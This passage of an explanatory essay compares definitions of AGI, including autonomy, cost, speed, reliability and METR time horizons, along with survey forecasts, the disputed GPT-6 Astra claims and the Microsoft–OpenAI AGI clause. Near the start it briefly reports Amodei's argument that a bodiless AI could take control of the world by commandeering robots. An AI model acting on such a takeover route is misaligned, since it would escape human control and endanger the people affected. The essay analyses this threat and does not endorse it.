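- can run as millions of copies on the hardware used to train it, and the copies can work separately or together.

The clause about bodies combines an exclusion with a requirement. A machine that could design an experiment but not operate a laboratory robot would not meet the requirement. Powerful AI's ability to do the physical part of a nurse's job would depend on which robots the hospital owned. Amodei repeats the list in *The Adolescence of Technology*, where he answers the objection that a machine without a body could not take control of the world. He replies that it could commandeer existing robots, such as self-driving cars, or build new ones. That is relevant to how dangerous the machine might become, but it doesn't give hospitals a way to provide physical care today.

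Oddly, the clause about copies would exclude the same model if engineers found a way to train it on a thousandth of the hardware. The model would be just as capable and much cheaper to make, but the smaller amount of hardware could run only thousands of copies.

The physicist Anthony Aguirre requires AGI to combine autonomy, generality and intelligence. In *What are AGI and superintelligence?*, from Keep the Future Human, he defines full AGI as a system that can autonomously do roughly all human intellectual tasks at expert level or better, learn efficiently and transfer its knowledge to new fields. He accepts that no human could meet this standard. AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, is too narrow to qualify. He would call a system "partial" AGI if it did most tasks at expert level but had only limited autonomy.

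Aguirre's full AGI works "with no needed help or oversight". This rules out only oversight the machine needs, so a machine that could work alone would still qualify if a company kept a supervisor for legal reasons. Similarly, the survey definitions count work as automatable even if no firm has automated it yet.

| Condition | A definition that includes it | A definition that does not |
|---|---|---|
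| Autonomy | OpenAI Charter ("highly autonomous") | Genewein and colleagues (median human performance on most cognitive tasks) |
| Cost | HLMI ("more cheaply") | OpenAI Charter |
| Speed | Amodei (10 to 100 times human speed) | HLMI |
| Reliability | Majumdar (an allowed failure rate) | Amodei |
| Learning after release | Aguirre (efficient learning) | Amodei |
| A single system | Aguirre ("AI system") | HLMI ("machines") |

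### Working without help

Autonomy comes in degrees. For a company's quarterly tax return, a prompted machine fills in each section when someone asks it to. A supervised machine prepares the whole return, but an accountant approves it before it is filed. A self-directed machine detects that the return is due, gathers the records and files the return.

*Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) separates autonomy, the capacity to operate without external guidance, from goal-directed behaviour, which includes forming objectives. A thermostat can run all winter without guidance, but a person sets the temperature. The machine Amodei describes receives its tasks from someone else and then works alone. Aguirre expects full AGI to be able to run a company, which would involve deciding what to do as well as doing it.

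Anthropic's own research shows how requiring autonomy can change whether AI meets a definition of AGI. METR examined the company's internal data between August and October 2026. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, although the figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed roughly 80 per cent of the acceleration to the use of AI, also with a lot of uncertainty. But it heard that research was advancing mainly with help from AI rather than through fully autonomous contributions.

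Under a definition that doesn't mention autonomy, a tester could credit the models with every research task they did well after a person set it up. The words "highly autonomous" in the OpenAI Charter's definition would rule out most of that work. But models that researchers use as assistants might still be able to work alone. Outsiders also have little evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

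### Cost and speed

HLMI has to be "unaided", better than human workers and cheaper. A machine can meet each of these conditions without meeting all of them at once. Suppose a human translator charges $60 per contract and is 95 per cent accurate. A machine has a fast mode that costs $2 and is 70 per cent accurate, and a careful mode that costs $90 and is 96 per cent accurate. Its developer could truthfully advertise it as more accurate than the translator in one mode and cheaper in the other, but neither mode meets both conditions. Testers therefore have to check all the conditions with the same settings.

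A firm might still save money by paying a lawyer $30 to check each draft from the fast mode. If she catches every error and each new attempt has the same 70 per cent chance of success, a correct contract takes about 1.43 attempts on average (1/0.7). At $32 per attempt, that costs about $46, well below the translator's price. The firm would have good reason to replace its translator, but the machine would not be HLMI because it needed the lawyer.

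A cost condition also makes the arrival of AGI depend on prices. If the price of the careful mode fell from $90 to $50, the machine would beat the translator on both counts even though its abilities had not changed.

A speed condition can also change whether a system counts as AGI. An autonomous machine that outperformed the best humans at every job but worked at human speed would meet the OpenAI Charter's definition but not Amodei's. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes current AI agents as typically several times faster than people on the software tasks the agents complete, largely because they take fewer actions.

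Amodei acknowledges that the physical world may limit how quickly a fast-thinking system gets results. A biology project with 40 hours of thinking and 60 hours of waiting for cells to grow would take 64 hours instead of 100 at 10 times human speed, and just over 60 hours at 100 times human speed. A drafter who cares about finished projects should set a limit on total time, because the two ends of Amodei's range differ by less than four hours in this example.

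### Learning on the job, and how many systems may do it

METR compares performance on its tasks with what a new employee or freelancer could do, since neither would know the project beforehand. That is a reasonable standard for the first week of a job. But suppose a firm hires a graduate and a machine that do equally well at first. After six months, the graduate knows the firm's software and finishes in 2 hours a job that used to take her 10, while the machine still starts every job knowing only what it knew on its first day. A definition with no learning requirement might count the machine as her equal based on the first week. Aguirre's definition would not, because the machine has failed to acquire a skill that she picked up from ordinary work.

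The dispute over whether one system must do everything is partly about design. R&D World reports that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, expects a single kind of model to handle speech, images and text. Gary Marcus thinks this view is wrong about minds, which have different parts that work in different ways. His favourite AI system is AlphaFold 3, which is specialised rather than general-purpose.

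Marcus's view of the mind is a good reason not to require a single model. A person's brain has specialised parts, but we still credit the whole person with what those parts do together. Amodei similarly allows powerful AI to consist of several interacting models. As with harnesses, it matters more whether a person has to choose the right part for each job. If a hospital's software sent every request to the right program for reading scans, writing letters or planning shifts, it would be fair to judge the programs as one system.

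### METR's time horizons

Reliability is the condition with the most data. METR's time horizon is the length of task that a model is predicted to complete at a given success rate, where length is how long the task takes a human expert. emptysqua.re's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, a review of the METR paper with the same title, mentions speeding up a Python program by running it on a graphics processor, a job that takes a specialist about 8 hours. A model that completes tasks of that length half the time has a 50 per cent horizon of 8 hours. The horizon measures the difficulty of the task, not how long the model works on it.

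METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026, with a 50 per cent horizon of at least 16 hours. In a November 2026 essay, *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam puts the model's 80 per cent horizon at about 4 hours. If a definition required a machine to do software tasks that take a person a full 8-hour day, Mythos Preview would pass at a required success rate of 50 per cent but fail at 80 per cent.

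METR finds these horizons by fitting a logistic curve, an S-shaped line that shows how the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. If we take 16 and 4 hours as exact, the curve through them is

success rate = 1 / (1 + t/16)

where t is the length of the task in hours. Extending the curve gives a rough idea of how quickly a stricter condition shrinks the horizon.

| Required success rate | Longest task |
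|---|---|
| 50% | 16 hours |
| 80% | 4 hours |
| 90% | About 1 hour 47 minutes |
| 99% | About 10 minutes |

The last row is only an illustration. METR does not report 99 per cent horizons because measuring them would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty ones could distort the result. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take people 2 minutes are almost as hard for AI as tasks that take 30 minutes. A small error in the measured success rate could therefore greatly change a horizon in that range. For the same reason, progress from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than progress from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

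Longer tasks give a model more chances to go wrong, so they test reliability even when the required success rate is only 50 per cent. If each step succeeds 99 per cent of the time and one mistake ruins the task, a model has an even chance of completing 69 steps. At 99.9 per cent, that rises to 693 steps. Real models can recover from some mistakes, and *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) attributes the growth in the length of tasks models can complete mainly to greater reliability and a better ability to adapt to mistakes.

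Random slips don't explain all the failures, however. If they did, the 80 per cent horizon would be about a third of the 50 per cent one. For GPT-5 it was less than a fifth, at 25 minutes against 2 hours 17 minutes, according to *tdko's Shortform*, a forum post. METR's results show why. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Running it again would help only with the mixed group. An employer could depend on GPT-5 for a third of the tasks if it could identify them in advance, but otherwise could expect success only about half the time.

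### Above 16 hours

When METR added Mythos Preview, it warned that its existing tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, so the model's exact horizon has to come from another source. Naam cites Benjamin Todd's estimate that the best available models can complete tasks that take people 30 to 40 hours, but Todd inferred this from Anthropic's index of general capabilities instead of timing people on tasks that long.

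In November 2026, METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues. It added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some capabilities were still growing exponentially, but the models were weaker at tasks that required judgement. When METR asked the models to design new tests for AI systems, its staff considered none of the tests useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

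METR's main suite consists of self-contained software tasks that a computer can mark. Naam argues that everyday work is much harder for AI. Using the companies' own figures, he estimates that models succeed 80 per cent of the time on real tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes his own adjustment for unclear requests and broken tools. He calculates that projections based on METR's chart are 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI.

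Part of the gap comes from how people measure the length of a task. METR times people who are new to a project, and someone who knows it well might finish up to ten times as fast, which would still leave a gap of three or four times. Staff also choose which jobs to give a model, so the company figures, unlike METR's, don't describe a fixed set of tasks. Even with these doubts, "80 per cent reliable" means little until the definition specifies whether the tasks are tidy test problems or requests people make at work.

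### Marcus and the reply that humans also err

Brockman told an interviewer that he considered himself "70 to 80% there" on AGI. He expects AGI within a couple of years and thinks it will still be jagged but able to do almost any intellectual task that people do on a computer. Marcus considers current systems far too erratic to count as AGI. In an October 2025 talk at the Royal Society, he gave examples of models that couldn't label the parts of an elephant, drew five hands when asked for three and produced wiring diagrams that "might actually kill people if they took them seriously".

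His case for requiring reliability depends on the cause of such mistakes as well as their number. He argues that these systems often have problems when a task differs from what they were trained on, a weakness he first wrote about in 1998. If he is right, an employer can't use a low error rate on familiar tasks to predict much about unfamiliar ones, and general intelligence is supposed to cope with both. Some of his examples may be out of date, but to refute the argument, testers would have to show that a newer model's error rate stayed low on tasks unlike its training data, not just that it could count hands.

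Chen and colleagues give the usual reply that humans make mistakes too. This has some force against METR's figures, because METR estimates the length of a task mainly from people's successful attempts, so the horizon doesn't show how often people fail. If experts completed only 65 per cent of the 16-hour tasks, a machine that completed half of them would be 15 percentage points behind rather than 50. Aguirre accepts occasional "dumb mistakes" even from a system that competes with experts.

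A machine that makes as few mistakes as a person may still not be good enough, because its mistakes can be more serious and harder to catch. Suppose a pharmacist makes 20 errors in 10,000 prescriptions, all of them wrong quantities that cost $50 each to put right. A machine filling the same number makes only 10 errors. Nine are wrong quantities, but the tenth is a dangerous combination of drugs that puts a patient in hospital at a cost of $40,000. The machine's errors cost $40,450 in total, compared with $1,000 for the pharmacist's. People also design their checks around the mistakes that other people make. A colleague who recounts the tablets will catch a wrong quantity, but may not think to look for an error that no pharmacist would make.

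A fairer condition would compare how often machines and professionals make serious errors when working under the same checks, and would include unfamiliar tasks. Testing it would be expensive. To be 95 per cent confident that a machine makes a serious error in fewer than 1 in 10,000 prescriptions, testers would have to see it fill about 30,000 without a serious error.

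## How the wording changes forecasts and verdicts

A single clause in a definition of AGI can move a forecast by decades or leave it unchanged, depending on what else the definition requires. It can also determine whether an existing machine counts as AGI.

### Requirements that machines must meet together

Suppose a definition of AGI requires machines to do office work, learn a new job within a month, make serious errors no more often than professionals do, and carry out physical work with a robot. If machines meet these requirements in 2028, 2031, 2033 and 2041 respectively, AGI arrives in 2041, the latest of the four dates. Without the physical work requirement, it arrives in 2033, eight years earlier. Dropping the learning requirement instead would not change the 2041 date, because machines meet two of the other requirements later.

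Suppose machines have a 50 per cent chance of meeting each of the four requirements by 2030, and success at one has no bearing on the others. The chance that they meet all four is 0.5⁴, or about 6 per cent. Removing one requirement doubles the chance to 12.5 per cent. Even if each requirement were 90 per cent likely, the chance of meeting all four would be only about 66 per cent.

The requirements probably aren't independent, though. Faster chips and better training methods would help machines meet all of them, and a war that stopped chip production would delay them all. If the requirements were fully correlated, machines would meet either all of them or none, and the chance would stay at 50 per cent however long the list was. The table also includes an intermediate case, which assumes a joint normal distribution, as the earlier calculation about people with above-median abilities did.

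| Requirements, each 50% likely by 2030 | Independent | Correlation of 0.5 | Fully correlated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 25% | 33% | 50% |
| 3 | 12.5% | 25% | 50% |
| 4 | 6% | 20% | 50% |

A lower chance by 2030 also means a later median date. Suppose that, from the start of 2026, machines have the same chance each year of meeting any requirement they haven't yet met. If they have an even chance of meeting a given requirement by the start of 2030, they will have an even chance of meeting all four of a set of independent requirements only in the second half of 2036.

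Real requirements also differ in difficulty, and the chance of meeting them all can't be higher than the chance of meeting the hardest. If machines had a 10 per cent chance of meeting the requirement for physical work by 2030, progress on office work could not raise the overall chance above 10 per cent. An exclusion therefore changes a forecast most when it removes the requirement that machines are likely to meet last.

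### Forecasts for different definitions

The research project AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers several times since 2016, asking when machines will do every task better and more cheaply than people, a milestone it calls high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). In the 2023 survey, reported by Grace and colleagues, the combined forecast gave HLMI a 50 per cent chance of arriving by 2047. Full automation of labour, which applies the same standard to every occupation, was given the same chance by 2116.

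AI Impacts published its next survey in September 2026, using answers from December 2024. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news article, the forecast date for HLMI had moved to 2042 and the date for full automation to 2098. The HLMI date was 2061 in the 2016 survey and 2059 in the 2022 survey, so it is now 19 years earlier than in 2016. The 56-year gap between the dates for HLMI and full automation in the latest survey is nearly three times as large as that change.

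Metaculus, a forecasting website open to the public, has two questions about AGI. The easier one, about "weakly general AI", requires a single system to pass four tests:

- a Turing test;
- a language test that involves working out what ambiguous pronouns refer to;
- the mathematics section of the SAT, a US college entrance exam;
- the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, which it has to learn in less than 100 hours of play.

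The harder question, about the "first general AI system", requires the system to pass a two-hour Turing test with judges who try to expose it as a machine, score highly on exam questions from many subjects, and solve programming problems. It also needs enough general robotic ability to assemble a detailed model car from instructions.

In July 2026, Metaculus's list of AGI questions gave August 2028 for the easier question and October 2032 for the harder one. The robotics requirement probably accounts for much of the four-year difference, because the exam and programming thresholds are modest by 2026 standards. The Turing test is harder too, so robotics may not explain the whole difference. Both questions also require someone to run the tests and announce the result, which could happen well after machines have the abilities.

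*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, notes that Metaculus forecasts have shortened from about 50 years away to about five years from 2025. This is true even of the version that requires robotics.

The Forecasting Research Institute used a much more demanding definition in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), which requires an AGI to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. When the institute surveyed its panel in April and May 2026, the median forecast for AGI was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting events.

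Those years assume that AGI arrives before 2100. The experts' median estimate was an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree it had arrived by then. Half of that is 40 per cent, so their answers imply roughly a 40 per cent chance of AGI by 2050, and the year when the chance reaches 50 per cent without the assumption must be later. A headline that gave 2050 without the condition would overstate the experts' confidence.

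| Event | Who answered | When | Date for a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI | AI researchers | 2023 | 2047 |
| Full automation of labour | AI researchers | 2023 | 2116 |
| HLMI | AI researchers | December 2024 | 2042 |
| Full automation of labour | AI researchers | December 2024 | 2098 |
| Weakly general AI | Metaculus forecasters | July 2026 | August 2028 |
| First general AI system | Metaculus forecasters | July 2026 | October 2032 |
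| AGI at the 90th percentile of professionals | Forecasting Research Institute experts | April–May 2026 | 2050, if before 2100 |
| AGI at the 90th percentile of professionals | Superforecasters | April–May 2026 | 2047, if before 2100 |

A looser definition produces much earlier dates. In October 2026 the website Cybernews surveyed 103 researchers who had contributed to papers on AI. It defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks, including tasks unlike those it was trained for, at least as well as a well-trained person. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 22.3 per cent thought AGI already existed, 24.3 per cent expected it within two years and 19.4 per cent in three to five years. In total, about two-thirds thought it already existed or was at most five years away.

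The 22.3 per cent figure represents 23 people. With so few respondents, the margin of error would be about 8 percentage points even if they were a random sample of researchers. More than half of the respondents also thought that AGI required a fundamental breakthrough.

### Separating the wording from the people

AI Impacts drew the respondents for both questions from the same pool of researchers, so differences between the two groups can't be the main reason they forecast full automation 56 years later than HLMI. The meaning of the definitions can't explain the gap either. Occupations consist of tasks, so full automation should come no later than HLMI.

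Portfolio reports that the survey's researchers don't know why the gap is so large, although differences in the definitions and in how they asked the questions may contribute. "Every task" may make people think of typical tasks, while "every occupation" may make them think of surgeons, priests and other workers who seem hard to replace.

Respondents may also have confused what machines could do with what employers would let them do. Sarma and colleagues describe full automation as requiring "economic deployment", but the survey told people to consider feasibility, not adoption. If researchers writing about forecasting can read the question that way, some respondents probably did too. This would explain part of the gap, because laws, customs and slow-moving firms could delay the replacement of workers long after machines could do the work.

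The framing of the question also affects forecasts, even when the definition stays the same. Researchers might ask for the year by which HLMI has a 50 per cent chance of existing, or for the chance that it will exist by a given year. Sarma and colleagues estimate that this choice shifts forecasts by 10 to 15 years. A five-year difference between two surveys with different framings would therefore be weak evidence that opinions had changed.

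Other gaps depend on who was surveyed. GovAI's *High-level machine intelligence* describes a 2018 study by the computer scientist Toby Walsh in which the median AI expert gave HLMI a 50 per cent chance by 2061. The median for non-experts, who were readers of a news article about AI, was 2039. In GovAI's own survey of the American public, the date was 2026, which proved too early. The Forecasting Research Institute's two groups differed by only three years, so the choice of respondents doesn't always matter much.

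Surveys are harder to compare when both their definitions and their respondents differ. HLMI has to cover physical work and be cheaper than people, while the Forecasting Research Institute's definition of AGI requires neither. Both requirements should make HLMI harder to reach, but the researchers surveyed by AI Impacts expected it in 2042, earlier than the institute's experts expected AGI. The institute's 90th-percentile standard could help explain its experts' later date, and so could differences between the two groups.

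The AI Impacts survey has limits too. Portfolio reports a response rate of about 10 per cent, with 1,580 people in the final analysis. The organisers think the sample probably underrepresents researchers at the leading AI companies, who now publish less in the conferences and journals where AI Impacts found its contacts. The answers were nearly two years old when they were published, so they do not reflect the models released in 2025 and 2026.

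A survey could separate these effects by randomly assigning people different definitions and asking otherwise identical questions. Some disagreement would remain even among people given the same definition. Sarma and colleagues point out that people with similar training who work in the same organisation and see the same data often reach very different conclusions about when AGI will arrive.

### The claims about GPT-6 Astra

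OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, ended a briefing with the words "Welcome to the AGI era". He said he personally believed that OpenAI had reached AGI, but left users to decide whether Astra qualified. Goldstuck's *AI is now superior to humans* adds that Brockman called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept" when reporters pressed him, and that OpenAI's launch page did not declare Astra AGI.

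Brockman had explained his view more fully in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the launch. He recalled that people at OpenAI once expected a single moment that everyone would recognise as AGI, and said it hadn't happened like that. He thinks the important question is whether a system can learn from its user and adapt to their needs. He considers it a detail whether the system does so by changing its weights or by writing things down in a scratchpad.

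That definition is based on functional reproduction and requires the system to learn, but it sets no threshold. Brockman didn't say how much the system must learn, how long it must remember what it learns or how many kinds of work it must do.

The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) says Huang used another definition, systems "generally smarter than humans", and attributes it to OpenAI's Charter. The Charter actually refers to autonomy and economically valuable work. An expert quoted by Information Age objected that "smarter" sounds intuitive until someone tries to measure it, and asked which tools, memory and other conditions the comparison would allow.

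Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, made a firmer claim on 6 September. "AGI has arrived," he wrote on X, adding that OpenAI had trained Astra on more than 100,000 Nvidia chips and that 400,000 more were coming. He did not define AGI. According to TechSpot, this was the second time in a year that he had announced it. The first was in March, when the test was whether an AI could build a billion-dollar company (Kahn, 2026, *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang says ‘We’ve achieved AGI.’*).

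Fortune (2026) reports that Gary Marcus asked whether Huang had a financial incentive to declare AGI. Huang plainly had one, since The Next Web notes that Nvidia had put $30 billion into OpenAI in February and had yet to book the revenue from the 400,000 chips. It adds that this doesn't make his claim false. The larger problem is that no test result could confirm or refute a claim that AGI has arrived when the person making it hasn't said what AGI is.

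### Comparing Astra with the proposed tests

The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026) responded by comparing Astra with tests that researchers had proposed over several decades. The society also has an interest in the outcome. It is associated with a conference and a journal with AGI in their names, so it has reason to want researchers, rather than companies, to define the term. Its method is still more open than Huang's, because readers can check each test and each piece of evidence.

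The table covers some of the tests on the society's list. For the first two, the society found evidence only from earlier GPT models. The remaining entries combine the scores the society collected with assessments by others.

| Test | What it requires | Evidence about Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Turing's imitation game | Conversation like a person's | Earlier GPT models only |
| Lovelace test | Creating something its designers can't account for through its design | Earlier GPT models only |
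| ARC-AGI-3 | Learning unfamiliar games | 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the harness |
| Employment test | Jobs that people ordinarily do | Scores on office and computer tasks, but not on whole jobs |
| Coffee test | Making coffee in a stranger's home | No robotics result among the scores collected |
| Levels of AGI, Competent | Matching the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks | No comparison with people across most tasks |

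An earlier model's success in the imitation game is fairly good evidence that Astra would pass too, since a more capable model can probably hold a conversation at least as well. But developers may train a newer model to sound less like a person. The Lovelace test becomes easier to pass as designers understand their own system less well, so a result may depend more on the designers' knowledge than on the machine's creativity.

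ARC-AGI-3 provides the most direct evidence, but ARC Prize says it is not claiming that Astra is AGI. The games have fixed rules and goals, unlike the open-ended real world. Walsh told Information Age that the test measures fluid intelligence and efficient adaptation, which are only part of AGI.

According to Diario TI's *¿Es GPT-6 Astra una AGI?*, the society cautiously concludes that the published evidence doesn't yet support the claim that Astra is AGI. The evidence doesn't show that Astra isn't AGI either, because nobody has given it some of the tests. The society also doesn't specify how many tests a machine must pass. Its list includes benchmarks for robots, scientific discovery and driving. If a machine had to pass them all, even a very capable substitute for an office worker would fail.

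### What other definitions make of the same evidence

OpenAI's Charter defines AGI as a highly autonomous system that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* concludes that Astra comes closer to meeting the autonomy condition than any earlier OpenAI model. Astra scored 72.6 per cent on OSWorld 2.0, which tests how well a model operates a computer, and took about 40 minutes per task. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 65.7 per cent and took 75 minutes.

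Evidence for the other part is weaker. Astra scored 59.3 per cent on Agents' Last Exam, a set of realistic office tasks, and 41.4 per cent on AutomationBench, which tests whether a model can complete a workflow with several steps. These scores measure the share of tasks completed, not the share on which Astra outperformed people, so taking "most" to mean more than half of the tasks would not justify passing Astra on the first benchmark or failing it on the second.

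HLMI also requires machines to be cheaper than people. ARC Prize paid people about $12.78 per attempt at its games, plus $5 for each game they finished. Astra's best run cost $18,817, enough at those rates to pay people to finish about 1,000 games, far more than the test contains. Astra used fewer moves than the median person on nearly every level, so it was better by that measure but not cheaper.

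The comparison also depends on what counts as a cost. ARC Prize says most of the payment to people is for their time and willingness to take part. The energy their brains used would cost less than a tenth of a cent per game. ARC Prize's own definition requires a system to acquire skills "as efficiently as a human can". Astra meets that requirement on these games if efficiency is measured in moves, but not if it is measured in money or energy.

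Changes in a test can affect a verdict as much as changes in a definition. At launch, Astra scored 61 on Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index, which combines results from several benchmarks. Goldstuck notes that this matched Sol's score and trailed Claude Fable 5.1's 66. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* treats the unchanged score as evidence against OpenAI's claims of progress. But Artificial Analysis revised the index on 7 September, which lowered Astra's score to 53 and moved it into joint first place with Fable 5.1 (*Announcing the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v4.3*).

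Live Science also reports that a draft announcement gave Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score as 98.6 per cent before the published version gave 99.9. Two doctoral researchers at Stanford, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, attributed OpenAI's changing figures to "benchmaxxing", or rerunning a test under slightly different settings to find the highest score. Both numbers appear in ARC Prize's results at different effort settings, so OpenAI could have just switched from one to the other. Choosing the higher score after seeing the results still favours the model. The 1.3-point difference hardly matters here, but choosing scores this way could decide the verdict on a system close to the pass mark.

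Analysts at the consultancy Forrester concluded that Astra was AGI. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* accuses independent critics of shifting the definition of AGI towards superintelligence. According to Diario TI, Forrester's three criteria are learning, collaboration and building tools. Diario TI adds that the analysts accept close supervision, count learning that lasts only one session and find collaboration still unreliable. A system whose learning lasts only one session would score zero for memory storage in *A Definition of AGI*.

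Forrester's criticism is aimed partly at Marcus, who helped write *A Definition of AGI* but answered Huang with a different standard. As part of a bet, Marcus and Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, had proposed ten tasks, including following the plot of a new film, learning a new video game and writing accurate biographies. AGI Society reports that both men would regard success at eight or more tasks as strong evidence of generality.

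Allowing two failures makes success much more likely. If the ten tasks were independent and each had a 50 per cent chance of being achieved by some date, the chance of achieving all ten would be about 0.1 per cent, while the chance of achieving at least eight would be about 5.5 per cent. But three of the tasks are to write books worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, write screenplays worthy of an Oscar and make discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize. A machine that could do the other seven would still need at least one of these to reach eight.

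Forrester is therefore right that the ten tasks set a standard above ordinary human ability. However, Marcus and Brundage offered success at eight of them as evidence of generality, so a machine that succeeds at only seven could still be general.

By some older definitions, AGI arrived before Astra. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, whom Musser interviewed for *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, still holds that it arrived with the first large language models, because learning language gave them an open-ended range of abilities. He treats their level of performance as a separate matter. Chen and colleagues required much stronger performance but still thought that the best models of early 2026 qualified.

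Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, told Musser that a truly intelligent system would not have to read the whole internet or use vast computing power to answer simple questions. It would read less than people do and learn better. Bach's standard restricts how a machine acquires its abilities, so a higher score on office work or mathematics, which Agüera y Arcas would not require, would not be enough to meet it.

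## Whether explicit clauses make a better definition

Brockman, Forrester and the AGI Society disagreed about GPT-6 Astra partly because they had different definitions in mind. One remedy is to write definitions that spell out their exclusions and conditions. The argument for doing so runs as follows:

1. Whether a machine passes a threshold depends on choices about tasks, people, scoring and conditions.
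2. If the definition doesn't state those choices, each judge has to make them, and two judges may choose differently.
3. If the definition does state them, independent judges with the same evidence will usually reach the same verdict.
4. Forecasts, contracts and rules need judges to agree.
5. Therefore, definitions written for those uses should state their choices.

When a machine's abilities are uneven, as with the systems of 2026, whether it counts as AGI depends on choices the definition leaves unstated. A machine that outdoes every professional at every job would count regardless of those choices.

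People fill the gaps differently. Fletcher and Khan cite a 2024 court filing in which Elon Musk claimed that GPT-4 and two of its successors had already achieved a form of AGI. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, doubted that anyone could reach AGI, according to a press report summarised by OODA Loop. Both men had money or a lawsuit at stake, so their definitions may not fully explain their disagreement.

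The weakest part of the argument is the claim that stating choices explicitly produces agreement. Two judges can still disagree about whether a machine meets an explicit condition such as "highly autonomous". Suppose a definition has six clauses and two judges agree on each clause 95 per cent of the time. If their disagreements are independent, they will agree on all six only 74 per cent of the time (0.95⁶). Adding clauses that need judgement can therefore increase disagreement. Even GDPval's expert graders, who could see the finished work, agreed with each other only 71 per cent of the time.

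Readers can also overlook a clause, as RAND's report did with the surveys' instruction to consider feasibility, not adoption.

Aguilera Briones gives a deeper reason for doubt by comparing intelligence with the "essentially contested concepts" that the philosopher W. B. Gallie identified in art, politics and morality in 1956. Competent people keep disagreeing about such concepts because their values differ. Clauses can't end that kind of disagreement, but they can separate it from the factual question of whether a machine meets a definition. Two people may agree that it does and still disagree about whether it deserves the name AGI.

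Contracts and rules need a way to reach a verdict, but that doesn't require a precise definition. They can name someone whose decision is final or avoid the disputed word, and Microsoft and OpenAI tried both.

### The Microsoft–OpenAI clause

When Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in 2019, OpenAI said it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies". If OpenAI achieved AGI, Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to the technology. The contract became public years later as an exhibit in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. It defines AGI as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work", according to TechYes' *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed*.

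OpenAI's Charter has almost the same definition but says "systems". Read literally, the contract requires a single system, whereas a collection of specialised programs might satisfy the Charter. The two definitions otherwise leave the same questions open.

A 2023 agreement added a financial test. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, quotes a report by The Information, which had seen documents that OpenAI gave its investors. According to the report, AGI would exist only when OpenAI had developed systems with "the ability to generate" the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion in total. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* describes this as an addition to the work-based definition. OpenAI was losing money at the time and didn't expect an annual profit until 2029.

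Accountants can check profit that a company has already earned, but companies can only predict how much profit a system is able to generate. Suppose OpenAI expected a newly finished system to earn $12 billion a year for nine years, or $108 billion in total, while Microsoft expected $8 billion a year, or $72 billion in total. The companies would disagree about whether the system was AGI even though they agreed about what it could do.

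The contract also had to specify who would decide whether AGI had been achieved. Until October 2025 only OpenAI could declare AGI, and Microsoft reportedly worried that it would do so too early (Fortune, 2025). According to OODA Loop's summary, Altman and other OpenAI executives believed they were close to being able to declare AGI, and Microsoft was pushing to remove the clause.

The companies instead agreed that an independent expert panel would verify any declaration by OpenAI. OpenAI (2025) listed what depended on the panel's verdict:

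- OpenAI's revenue-share payments to Microsoft would continue until the panel verified AGI.
- Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until the panel verified AGI or until 2030, whichever came first.
- Microsoft's exclusive rights to OpenAI's technology, and its exclusive right to offer OpenAI's models to developers through its Azure cloud service, would last "until Artificial General Intelligence".

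Microsoft's rights to models and products no longer depended on AGI. They ran to 2032 and covered models developed after it.

The panel protected Microsoft against an early declaration, but under the announced terms it could act only after OpenAI had made one. The announcement did not name the panel's members or set out a test for them to apply. OpenAI would gain from an early verdict and Microsoft from a late one, so each had a reason to interpret unclear wording in its own favour. Fletcher and Khan make the related point that a contractual threshold may reward delay and vagueness about what a system can do.

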